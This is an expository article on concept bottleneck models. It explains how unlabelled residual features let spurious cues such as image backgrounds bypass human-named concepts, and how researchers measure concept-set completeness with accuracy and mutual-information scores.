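# How shortcuts get past concept bottleneck models through unlabelled residual features

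## Concept bottleneck models and why some carry unlabelled features

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first predicts a fixed list of human-named concepts, called the concept set, from an input such as a photograph of a bird. These concepts might include "black wings" or "cone-shaped bill". It then uses only those predictions to predict a label, such as the bird's species. Researchers build models this way so that a person can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong. If the species also depends on something outside the concept set, the model loses accuracy, and many designers compensate by adding learned features that have no names. Those features can carry any information in the photograph that helps predict the label, including the forest behind the bird.

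### Two predictors, three ways to train them

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form. A concept predictor g turns the input x into one score per named concept, and a label predictor f turns those scores into a label, so the whole model computes ŷ = f(g(x)). Given a photograph of a goldfinch, g might return 0.95 for "black wings" and 0.9 for "cone-shaped bill". f then returns "American goldfinch" from these and the other scores, without receiving the photograph. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary image classifier into such a model by resizing one layer to one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty for each neuron whose output differs from the human annotation of its concept. The annotations are needed only during training.

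There are three ways to train the pair. In independent training, f learns to predict the label from the true concepts, g learns separately to predict the concepts, and the two are combined only at test time. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's scores, including their errors. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A smaller λ gives the label loss more relative weight, and as λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network trained without concept supervision.

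Koh and colleagues compared the three on bird photographs and knee X-rays. For the X-rays, the label is an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, and the error is the root mean square error (RMSE) in that grade.

| Training | What f learns from | Wrong species, birds | RMSE, knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | scores from a finished g | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | scores from a g that is still changing | 19.9% | 0.418 |
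| Ordinary network | no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduces accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task, and joint training recovers most of the loss. However, joint training can also change what each concept neuron represents, and later work gives reason to suspect the recovered accuracy.

### Interventions, and hard and soft concepts

A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept with a chosen value at test time and recomputes the label. For example, a radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is an X-ray artefact can correct its score and get a new arthritis grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this, correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Because the edit changes only a number inside the model, it shows how f uses a concept, not what causes arthritis.

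Interventions can also increase the error. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, which put heavy weight on predicting the knee grade, substituting the true concepts made the error slightly worse because the neurons no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) distinguishes hard concepts, which f receives as 0 or 1, from soft concepts, which it receives as probabilities. The goldfinch's 0.95 and 0.9 are soft, and rounding turns both into 1. Rounding often discards much more than the model's confidence, and information theory gives a way to measure how much is lost.

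### Counting information with two coins

The entropy of a label, H(Y), is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Conditional entropy, H(Y|C), is the average uncertainty that remains once another variable, C, is known. Mutual information, I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), is how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y on average. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, prefer mutual information to correlation because it is zero only when the two variables are independent, whereas correlation detects only straight-line relationships.

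Suppose someone tosses a penny and a dime, and the label is the number of heads. Zero and two each have probability ¼ and one has probability ½, which makes H(Y) = 1.5 bits. Let the only named concept be "the penny shows heads". Once that is known, two equally likely totals remain, so H(Y|C) = 1 bit and the concept has supplied half a bit. The input X, a photograph of both coins, would settle the total completely. What the photograph adds to the concept is the conditional mutual information

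I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,X) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

A concept set is complete when this quantity is zero. Here it is far from zero, because nobody named the dime.

Now suppose g scores the penny 0.9 when the dime also shows heads and 0.8 when it does not. Both scores round to 1, correctly reporting heads on the penny, but f can use the difference between them to infer which side the dime shows. If g does something similar when the penny shows tails, f can always recover the missing bit. This extra information in a named concept's score is called concept leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its size as I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c), where c is the hard concept and ĉ the soft score. In the coin example, the leakage is one bit, and concept accuracy does not fall.

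### Leakage through the concept scores

Real networks can apparently predict a concept accurately without using the part of the image that the concept describes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, for bird concepts that the models had predicted correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg.

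That evidence is suggestive at best, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that saliency methods are poorly suited to these models. The annotations may also be partly responsible. In the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts the concept. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports a comparison on chest X-rays that fits this explanation. Different concepts drew on distinctly different parts of the input when each image was labelled individually, but all the concepts had very similar maps when each class had a single set of labels.

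A second test by Margeloiu and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck, one model for each of the ten concepts. Label predictors given the true value of the one concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models, which had only their own score for that concept, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 achieved with all ten concepts. A neuron that only estimated a concept such as joint space narrowing could hardly beat the true value by so much, so it must have carried other information about the X-ray.

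Margeloiu and colleagues blamed leakage on joint training, which rewards g for helping with the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without that reward. Their task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image and true concept labels could give no better than 50% accuracy. They trained g first, on the concepts alone, and froze it. When they then trained f on g's scores, it reached 69% accuracy.

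A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary g has learned for the concept, and some digits look less like a four than others do. The "is a four" score therefore tracked the main direction along which the images vary (a correlation of −0.72), and position along that direction was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. The score carries this extra information because it is a continuous number, even though the model was not trained to include it.

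Rounding the scores removes the effect. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran their own version of the digit experiment and got 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard (rounded) ones.

Hard concepts can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the named concepts with 100 meaningless ones, each recording which side of a random plane an image fell on, and hard versions of these still predicted odd or even with 78% accuracy on four of the digits. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) raises the same concern about irrelevant concepts in general. An auditor can at least find this information in the concept list, where it is recorded as 0s and 1s, but can't do the same for information carried in the decimals of a soft score.

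### The second route

Hard concepts have a price, and it explains much of what followed. Margeloiu and colleagues had concluded that independent training might be the only kind that works as intended, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) traces the next steps: independent training on hard concepts lowered accuracy, so Havasi and colleagues gave the missing information a channel of its own. The label predictor then has two inputs,

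y = f(c, r),

where c stands for the named concepts and r for the residual channel, a set of learned features without human labels. Papers also call it a side channel, a sidechannel or a bypass, and they sometimes call its individual features unknown concepts. Its form varies, from a long vector of real numbers to a few binary switches.

Designers add unlabelled features mostly because complete concept sets are rare. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), concepts typically do not fully determine the label in real-world tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, attributes this to the expense of annotation and the impossibility of knowing in advance every concept a future task will need. Automatic methods for finding concepts have not solved the problem, since models built on them still tend to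 perform worse than ordinary networks.

Adding unlabelled features can greatly increase accuracy. Zabounidis and colleagues deliberately used an incomplete set of concepts, 20 broad categories, to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. The plain bottleneck model classified 11% of the photographs correctly, and 20% when given the true categories. With an unrestricted residual channel, it classified 60% correctly.

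A model may need unlabelled features even when its concept set is complete. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that a label predictor may be too simple for the task. A linear predictor cannot compute "exactly one of these two concepts is present" from those concepts alone, but it can if a residual feature encodes whether both are present. In that case, the residual feature combines concepts the model already has.

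In their original paper on concept bottleneck models, Koh and colleagues suggested a side channel for incomplete concept sets, but warned that it would undermine interventions. If the side channel r also contains information about wing colour, the label predictor f can still use that information after someone overwrites the wing-colour score. Debot and Marra note that f could even ignore the concepts and rely only on the side channel.

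Adding an unlabelled neuron also does not stop the labelled ones from carrying hidden information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent concepts, using a model with labelled neurons for two of them and a spare neuron for the third. They measured how well each neuron predicted the third concept, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labelled neurons scored about 0.75 without the spare neuron and almost 0.7 with it, and the spare neuron did not reliably encode the third concept. The model was trained jointly and used soft concepts, so information could pass through both the labelled neurons and the spare one.

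Hard concepts close the first route, through the concept values c, but leave the second open because rounding c doesn't change the residual features r. Even if r contains only eight binary features, they have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code without using any of the named concepts.

In another experiment, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They paired each species with one kind of background for training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network's error rate on species was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck model. Many species share each concept, so birds with black wings appeared against many backgrounds, and the background was a poor predictor of that concept. A residual channel has no concept labels and learns from the species label, as the ordinary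 network did, so it can learn the same correlation between species and background.

### The datasets

Six sets of images recur in the experiments on residual channels.

- **CUB** has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, usually with 112 yes/no concepts for colours, shapes and patterns.
- **AwA2** (Animals with Attributes 2) has about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes for each kind.
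- **CIFAR-100** has 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, five to each of the 20 broad categories that serve as concepts.
- **OAI**, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, has 36,369 knee X-rays with an arthritis grade as the label and ten clinical signs as concepts.
- **CelebA** has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes/no attributes, one of which can serve as the label and others as concepts.
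- **MNIST-Addition** shows handwritten digits and asks for their sum; the digits are the concepts, so the concept set is complete by construction.

CUB's concept set can count as complete or incomplete, depending on which annotations are used. The original annotations are noisy, and Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote, giving every bird of a species the same concepts. In tests by Zabounidis and colleagues, a plain bottleneck model identified 99% of the birds from their true concepts when it used the cleaned labels, but only 37% when it used the original labels for each photograph.

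## How a spurious cue passes through the residual channel

A residual channel has no concept labels, so it learns whatever helps predict the class label. Suppose a bird belongs to some species exactly when it has black wings and a hooked bill, and the concept set includes only the wings. The channel might carry a second copy of the wing colour, which is re-encoding. It might carry the shape of the bill, a real cause of the class label that is missing from the concept set. Or it might carry the forest background, a spurious cue, if most hooked-billed birds in the training photographs stand in forests.

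The literature tends to call all of this leakage. Zabounidis and colleagues use the word mainly for repeated concepts, whereas *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes leakage as an instance of shortcut learning. That description fits when the residual carries the forest background, but not when it carries the bill, because a rule based on wings and bill holds wherever the bird is standing.

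A residual channel that repeats a concept weakens interventions but gives no new information to a label predictor that already receives the concept accurately. Models may use the repeated concept anyway. Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied on their residual channels on MNIST-Addition, even with label predictors flexible enough to add the digits. Since that concept set is complete, anything useful in those channels must have been derivable from the named concepts.

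The bill and the forest do add something, and a small example shows how much.

### Wings, bill and background

Let C be 1 for black wings and M be 1 for a hooked bill. C and M are independent, each is 1 with probability 1/2, and the label is Y = C AND M. Only C is a named concept. The background S is 1 for forest and 0 for open water, and it equals M in 95% of the training photographs, whatever the colour of the wings.

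In half of the photographs C = 0, so Y = 0 and the label predictor f needs no further information. In the other half C = 1 and Y equals M. C gives no information about M, so a full bit of uncertainty remains there. On average,

H(Y|C) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 bit,

and the best accuracy from C alone is ½ · 100% + ½ · 50% = 75%. (A model that always answered "no" would do equally well, because only a quarter of the birds belong to the species.)

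Now add a residual channel with room for one bit. If it stores M, f can compute C AND M and is always right. If it stores S, f computes C AND S instead. This is right for every bird without black wings and for 95% of the others, so accuracy is ½ · 100% + ½ · 95% = 97.5%. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Y|C,S) = ½ · h(0.05) ≈ 0.14 bit,

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The forest has supplied about 0.36 of the missing 0.5 bit.

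The table gives each model's accuracy when the background matches the bill as often as in training, when the two are unrelated, and when the pairing is nearly reversed.

| Residual stores | Uncertainty left in training | S = M in 95% | S = M in 50% | S = M in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 bit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| M (bill) | 0 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S | 0.14 bit | 97.5% | 75% | 52.5% |

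The S model scores 97.5% on new photographs from the same source, so testing it on them reveals little wrong. The residual channel doesn't help once the background is no longer correlated with the bill, and when the correlation reverses, the model does much worse than one without a residual channel.

Correcting the named concept does not help, because every error occurs on a bird with black wings, for which the model already has C = 1. The misleading value is S, which has no name, so no user would know to correct it.

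Correcting C does not change S indirectly either. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose modelling concepts and residual features with one joint Gaussian distribution, so that correcting a concept shifts each residual feature according to its covariance with that concept. But S is independent of C, so the covariance and the shift are both zero, a limit that Marcou and colleagues acknowledge. For the same reason, a training penalty on dependence between concepts and residual features would not penalise S, and it would not penalise M either.

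### Why the training loss does not separate M from S

The concept loss does not involve the residual features, so they change only in response to the label loss. For one photograph, the label loss is −log₂ of the probability that f gives to the correct label. With the best possible f, this loss averages H(Y|C,R) over many photographs, where R is the residual. Training therefore pushes R to encode anything in the photographs that reduces H(Y|C,R). Encoding M reduces it from 0.5 bit to 0, and encoding S instead reduces it to 0.14 bit.

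Both reductions depend only on how often each feature occurs with the label among birds with the same wing colour. The fact that the bill defines the species, while the forest is only background, does not affect either reduction.

M gives the lower loss, so the data contain some evidence for it, but not much. The rules C AND M and C AND S disagree only on black-winged birds with the "wrong" background, which make up 2.5% of the photographs, or 25 in every thousand. A large network can memorise those 25 photographs, and once it has, switching from the forest to the bill would no longer lower even the training loss.

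Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, and gives one condition for it that uses the same kind of quantity. The residual should satisfy I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C), meaning that it supplies all the information about the label that is in the photograph but not in the concepts. In the bird example, I(Y;X|C) is 0.5 bit. M supplies all of it, and S supplies 0.36 bit. If the background matched the bill in every training photograph, S would also meet the condition fully.

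Espinosa Zarlenga grants that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but regards shortcuts as a weakness of deep networks in general, not just concept-based models. An ordinary network could learn the forest shortcut from these photographs, but a model that passes only a hard and accurate C to its label predictor could not, and its accuracy would stay at 75% on any background. A residual channel removes that protection because it can carry the background to the label predictor.

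### Simplicity bias

A residual channel is more likely to store S than M if S is easier to learn, because neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two rules that both fit the data adequately. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with white swans and bears. Colour alone separates the swans from all bears except polar bears. Shape separates the two animals almost perfectly but requires a more complicated rule.

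To test how strong the tendency is, Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which each example consisted of 50 numbers. One number predicted the label with 95% accuracy using a single cut-off. Each of the other 49 predicted it perfectly, but the two classes alternated along it in seven bands, so a rule based on it needed six cut-offs. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, but this fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the simple number. The networks had ignored all 49 perfect predictors, even though they could learn them and reached 100% accuracy without the simple number.

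This closely resembles the black-winged half of the bird example. However, the data were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains why a background might be easy to learn. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less reliable. A background usually fills much more of a photograph than a bill does, so it may be more available.

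Hermann and colleagues also found little of this bias in linear models. Adding a single nonlinear hidden layer introduced it, and adding more layers increased it. Using a linear label predictor therefore probably doesn't prevent the bias, because the network that computes the residual features is usually deep and nonlinear.

Similar evidence comes from images that differ mainly in texture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad, smooth variations across the image), although the many fine-grained components predicted the label better. According to the paper, once the simple features begin to reduce the loss, they dominate the training signal and leave too little of it for the other features to develop.

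Whether the bias is inevitable is less clear. Hermann and colleagues conclude from a theoretical analysis that nonlinear networks will always have some of it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing only the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron, changed how much a network relied on each half of an image. But the researchers tuned each activation function on validation images in which only one half was informative. Assembling such images for bills and backgrounds requires already knowing what the shortcut is.

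The amount of training data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a form of data compression. Describing a rule p takes a fixed number of bits, L(p), and each training example costs extra bits to the extent that the rule predicts its label worse than the best possible rule does:

cost of p = L(p) + N · (extra bits per example),

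where N is the number of training examples. Their hypothesis is that a network learns the rule with the lowest total cost. In the bird example, the extra cost per photograph is 0.14 bit for the rule that uses S and zero for the rule that uses M. The M rule therefore becomes cheaper when N exceeds (L(M) − L(S)) / 0.14.

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 10,000 more bits to describe how to recognise a hooked bill than how to recognise a forest. The network should then switch from relying on the forest to relying on the bill at about 70,000 photographs, roughly six times the size of CUB. If the forest matched the bill in 99% of photographs instead of 95%, the switch would come at about 250,000.

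Marty and colleagues tested the hypothesis on coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the simple but unreliable cue. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually. Training on more data did not always lead networks to rely on the real cause. Some images also carried watermarks that revealed their source. The watermarks were hard to learn but predicted the labels better than the digit's shape did, and with enough images the networks came to rely on them.

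An incomplete concept set therefore makes a shortcut possible but doesn't guarantee one. The cue must also contain information about the label that the named concepts lack, I(Y;S|C) > 0, and it must be easier to learn from the available data than the missing cause. The harm appears later, when the cue is no longer correlated with the cause. These conditions seem plausible for unlabelled features. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a model that learned its own concepts from dash-camera images. Background features dominated, and the model ignored red lights.

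### Naming the bill

The obvious remedy is to annotate the bills and add M to the concept set. If f receives the true value of M, then C and M together determine the label, so I(Y;S|C,M) = 0. Storing S then no longer reduces the uncertainty about the label, so training no longer rewards learning the forest.

A network may use a cue even when the cue adds no information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. Another matched the label in only 90% of examples but was ten times larger, and the remaining 298 were noise. The model fitted the training data perfectly, yet it scored below 40% on test data in which the large input matched the label only 10% of the time.

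Puli and colleagues trace this to standard training, which moves towards the smallest weights that keep every example at least a set distance from the decision boundary. A large input needs only a small weight, and noise in the inputs lets the model memorise the examples that the cue gets wrong. A residual vector of several hundred real-valued features has room for such noise, unlike a one-bit channel, and its features can grow to any size while a hard concept remains 0 or 1.

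A more common difficulty is that, when the model is in use, f receives M̂, a prediction of M made from the photograph, instead of the true M. Suppose M̂ is right 90% of the time and S is right 95% of the time. With C and M̂, f reaches ½ · 100% + ½ · 90% = 95% accuracy. It reaches 97.5% with C and S, so there is again an incentive to store S.

Naming M may then make no difference to f's answers. When M̂ and S disagree, S is more likely to be right, so if f learns from these two values, its most accurate strategy is to follow S every time. An f that does this ignores M̂, so correcting M̂ by hand does not change its answers. On photographs where bill and background are unrelated, its accuracy is again 75%.

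S can be useful even when it is less accurate than M̂. If the two make mistakes on different photographs, S usually contains information about M that M̂ lacks, and storing S in the residual lowers the loss. Completeness must therefore hold for the predicted concepts, I(Y;X|Ĉ) = 0, not only for their labels. A completeness score based only on human annotations would not reveal this gap.

Giving f the true concepts while the residual features are still being trained can reduce the incentive. Zabounidis and colleagues train their models this way, but their aim is to keep extra information out of the concept scores. In the bird example, f would learn to use M and, apart from the effect that Puli and colleagues found, would gain nothing from using S. When the model then ran on M̂, its accuracy would be 95% instead of 97.5%, but it would stay at 95% when the backgrounds changed, provided that M̂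 did not itself depend on the background.

But M̂ may well depend on it. The predictor of M learns from the same photographs, in which hooked bills tend to appear with forests, and simplicity bias affects it too. If it detected forests and reported them as hooked bills, its concept accuracy would be 95%, compared with 90% for a predictor that examined the bill. Koh and colleagues warned in a footnote to their original paper that models can learn spurious correlations and still achieve high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed.

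*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A concept predictor may learn the background as evidence for wings even when it trains only on concept labels, and joint training increases the risk. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same problem in linear classifiers that detect concepts from a network's internal activity, which often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

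Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose swapping concept predictors between independently trained models and measuring how much accuracy falls. On CUB, with full concept labels, it fell by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the concept predictors had not developed encodings that only their own label predictors could use. It is much weaker evidence against a shared spurious cue, because predictors trained on the same photographs could all have learned to rely on the same background.

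Even if the predictor for M learns the forest, naming M still lets a person correct its output. If a model has no residual channel and its label predictor computes C AND M̂, a person who looks at the bill can replace M̂ with the true value of M and get the right label on any background.

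## Checking whether the concept set is complete

Whether to name another concept or add a residual channel depends on how much information about the label the existing concepts leave out. I(Y;X|C) measures this gap and is zero when the concept set is complete. It was half a bit in the bird example, but that calculation used the known rule for the species. In a real dataset nobody knows the rule, so researchers have to estimate the gap from examples.

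### Counting correct answers

An early measure used accuracy. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether a set of concepts was enough to explain a network that someone had already trained. The main term of their completeness score is

max over g of P( y = argmax h(g(c(x))) ),

where c(x) stands for the concept scores, g turns those scores back into the network's internal features, and h is the rest of the network. In other words, they rebuild the features from the concept scores alone, run the remaining layers, and count how often the correct label comes out. In their experiments g was a small network with 500 hidden units.

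The same score also works when there is no network to explain. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version in which the label replaces the network's prediction, and the main term becomes the best accuracy any classifier can reach from the concepts. If that accuracy is too low, users can label more concepts and try again.

For a single yes/no concept and a yes/no label, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula that doesn't require training g. With "yes" coded as +1 and "no" as −1, the main term is ½ + ½ · (the average of |mean label| over the two values of the concept). Birds without black wings have a mean label of −1, and those with black wings have a mean label of 0, so the wing concept gets ½ + ½ · (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 0.75.

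The wing concept removes 0.31 of the 0.81 bit of uncertainty about the label, but judged by accuracy it adds nothing, because always answering "no" also gives 75%.

Accuracy can also miss information that the concepts lack. Suppose the concepts put the chance of some species at 75%, and the photograph would change this to 60% for half of the birds and 90% for the other half. The best guess is "yes" in every case, so the photograph doesn't improve accuracy, but it still supplies about 0.09 bit of information about the species. Havasi and colleagues make the general point that a perfect score on Yeh and colleagues' measure does not imply that I(Y;X|C) is zero.

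### A score based on information

Havasi and colleagues propose a ratio instead:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X).

The score divides the information the concepts give about the label by the information the concepts and the photograph give together. The two quantities differ by I(Y;X|C), the information the photograph adds once the concepts are known. This is zero when the concept set is complete, so the score is then 1. The score is 0 when the concepts give no information about the label.

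Neither quantity is easy to compute from photographs, so Havasi and colleagues estimate both with a model that has a residual channel of yes/no features, z:

1. They train the model on the true concepts and labels. This gives a predictor of z from the photograph and a label predictor that uses c and z.
2. They train a second, small network to guess z from the concepts alone. They call it the amortization network.
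3. For each example, they compute the probability of the correct label twice, once with z drawn from the photograph and once with z drawn from the amortization network's guess.
4. They average the logarithm of each probability over the dataset and add H(Y). The version with guessed z estimates the numerator, and the version with z from the photograph estimates the denominator.

The estimated denominator therefore includes only what the residual channel has learned, and this matters a great deal in the bird example. H(Y) is 0.81 bit there and the wing concept leaves 0.5 bit of uncertainty, so the numerator is always 0.31 bit.

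| Residual stores | Information from C | Information from C and residual | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (bill) | 0.31 bit | 0.81 bit | 0.38 |
| S (forest) | 0.31 bit | 0.67 bit | 0.47 |
| nothing | 0.31 bit | 0.31 bit | 1 |

The true completeness score is 0.38, because the photographs show the bill whether or not the model has learned to use it. A model that relies on the shortcut makes the concepts seem more complete than they are, and a model whose residual channel has learned nothing makes them seem fully complete.

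A score near 1 can therefore mean either a good concept set or a bad residual channel. To guard against a bad channel, Havasi and colleagues added unknown concepts until accuracy stopped improving. They needed 20 for hospital records and 100 for CUB. An auditor can also check that the residual model is as accurate as an ordinary network. Neither precaution reliably reveals reliance on the forest, because a model with extra capacity may still not learn to use the bill, and the ordinary network may rely on the forest too.

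Havasi and colleagues tested the completeness score by leaving out concepts. Their task was to predict a hospital early warning score, from 0 to 15, from a patient's vital signs, with 22 concepts such as "severe fever". They trained models with one group of concepts, then two, and so on, and the completeness score rose towards 1 as they added groups, as intended. But a complete set did not guarantee good predictions. With all 22 concepts, their best model got the exact warning score right only 48.5% of the time and predicted every concept correctly in only 41% of cases.

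Havasi and colleagues also treat the completeness score as a guide to how heavily a model relies on its residual channel. Debot and Marra reject that use, and their counterexample is convincing. In it, the concept set is complete, and a linear label predictor gives zero weight to everything except one residual feature. If that feature contains only information that the concepts also contain, the completeness score is 1, even though the prediction uses none of the named concepts. Reliance therefore needs a separate measure, and Debot and Marra propose the sidechannel independence score.

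### A classifier trained on true concepts

Anyone with concept annotations can run an easier check before building a bottleneck model. They train a classifier to predict the label from the true concepts alone and measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen. Margeloiu and colleagues called such a classifier a "concept oracle". On the knee X-rays, its error was low when it received all ten clinical signs, which suggested that the signs together describe the arthritis grade well.

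Marcou and colleagues ran the check with a linear classifier on CUB, AwA2 and a cut-down version of each. The table compares their results with those of an ordinary network and a bottleneck model with hard concepts, which both take the photographs as input.

| Concept set | Linear classifier, true concepts | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model, hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 100% | 68.6% | 69.6% |
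| CUB, 22 concepts | 84.9% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 100% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 76.2% | 92.5% | 68.2% |

(The ordinary network's accuracy varies between versions of the same dataset because Marcou and colleagues matched the size of its last hidden layer to the number of concepts.)

CUB-Incomplete and AwA2-Incomplete are standard benchmarks for incomplete concept sets. Both keep all the original photographs and classes but only some of the concepts. CUB's 112 concepts fall into 28 groups, such as the possible colours of the wing. To make CUB-Incomplete, researchers keep seven groups chosen at random, which contain 22 concepts in total. These groups are bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. AwA2-Incomplete keeps nine attributes: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary.

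In the table, an ordinary network identifies 92.5% of the AwA2 animals from their photographs, while perfect knowledge of the nine concepts is enough to identify only 76.2%. The photographs must therefore contain information that the concepts lack.

CUB with 22 concepts is harder to judge because the true concepts alone give 84.9% accuracy, far more than the 64.8% from the photographs alone. The set would still be incomplete if the photographs added useful information to the concepts. Testing this directly requires a classifier that receives both. When Marcou and colleagues give their residual model the 22 true concepts along with the photographs, its accuracy exceeds 90%, so this set is also incomplete.

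Another way to look for gaps is to train bottleneck models with increasing numbers of concepts and see whether accuracy is still rising when the full set is used. Espinosa Zarlenga plots such a curve for CUB. Removing concepts lowered accuracy most in the independently trained models, whose label predictors learn from true concepts. At 22 concepts, an independently trained model reached 47.6%, very close to Marcou and colleagues' hard model. Models that allow more leakage lost less accuracy because their concept scores carried some of the missing information. An auditor who plots the curve using jointly trained models will therefore underestimate what the concept set lacks.

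### Labels averaged by species

The two scores of 100% are weaker evidence than they look. All photographs of a class share the same concept labels, so each class has a fixed profile of 0s and 1s, and a classifier given the true concepts can be perfect as long as no two classes have the same profile. Even a linear classifier can do this by choosing the class whose profile matches the most concepts, because the number of matches is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant.

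Espinosa Zarlenga accordingly describes CUB as complete "by construction". The labels need not describe birds for the set to be complete. Suppose someone tossed a coin 20 times for each of the 200 species and recorded the results as 20 concepts. Each of the 19,900 pairs of species would have about a one in a million chance of matching on every toss. With roughly 98% probability, all the species would have different profiles, and the coin tosses would form a complete concept set.

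The majority vote behind CUB's profiles can give a photograph the label "black wings" even when a branch hides the wings, so the label may give the classifier information that is not in the photograph. Havasi and colleagues saw a sign of this on CUB. As they added concepts, their completeness score reached 1 while accuracy from the true concepts was still rising. They attribute this to some of the later concepts, such as the colour of a belly that is out of view, which help identify the species but are not visible in the image. Such concepts raise accuracy from true labels without reducing what the photograph can add.

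Zabounidis and colleagues found that the model identified only 37% of the birds when given the true concepts from the original, unaveraged annotations. The same model identified 47% when it predicted the concepts from the photographs itself, probably because a concept predictor learns from many photographs and smooths out some of the annotators' mistakes. Adding a residual channel raised accuracy to 76%.

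Random annotation errors increase H(Y|C), and the photograph can be used to correct many of them, so I(Y;X|C) goes up even if the list of 112 concepts includes every relevant one. We therefore can't conclude from the 37% that the list omits most of what distinguishes the species. The averaged labels hide this problem and add information about the species that the photograph may not contain. Neither version shows how complete the concepts would be if someone labelled each photograph accurately, which a designer would want to know before deciding whether to add concepts.

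### Complete concepts and a linear label predictor

The check can also fail because the classifier is too simple. Debot and Marra's example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is present is a rule called exclusive or (XOR). A linear predictor answers "yes" when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is above zero, so to follow this rule it would need

w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, but also b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

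Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no weights satisfy both. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear classifier on the true concepts reaches at most 75% accuracy, which makes a complete concept set look incomplete.

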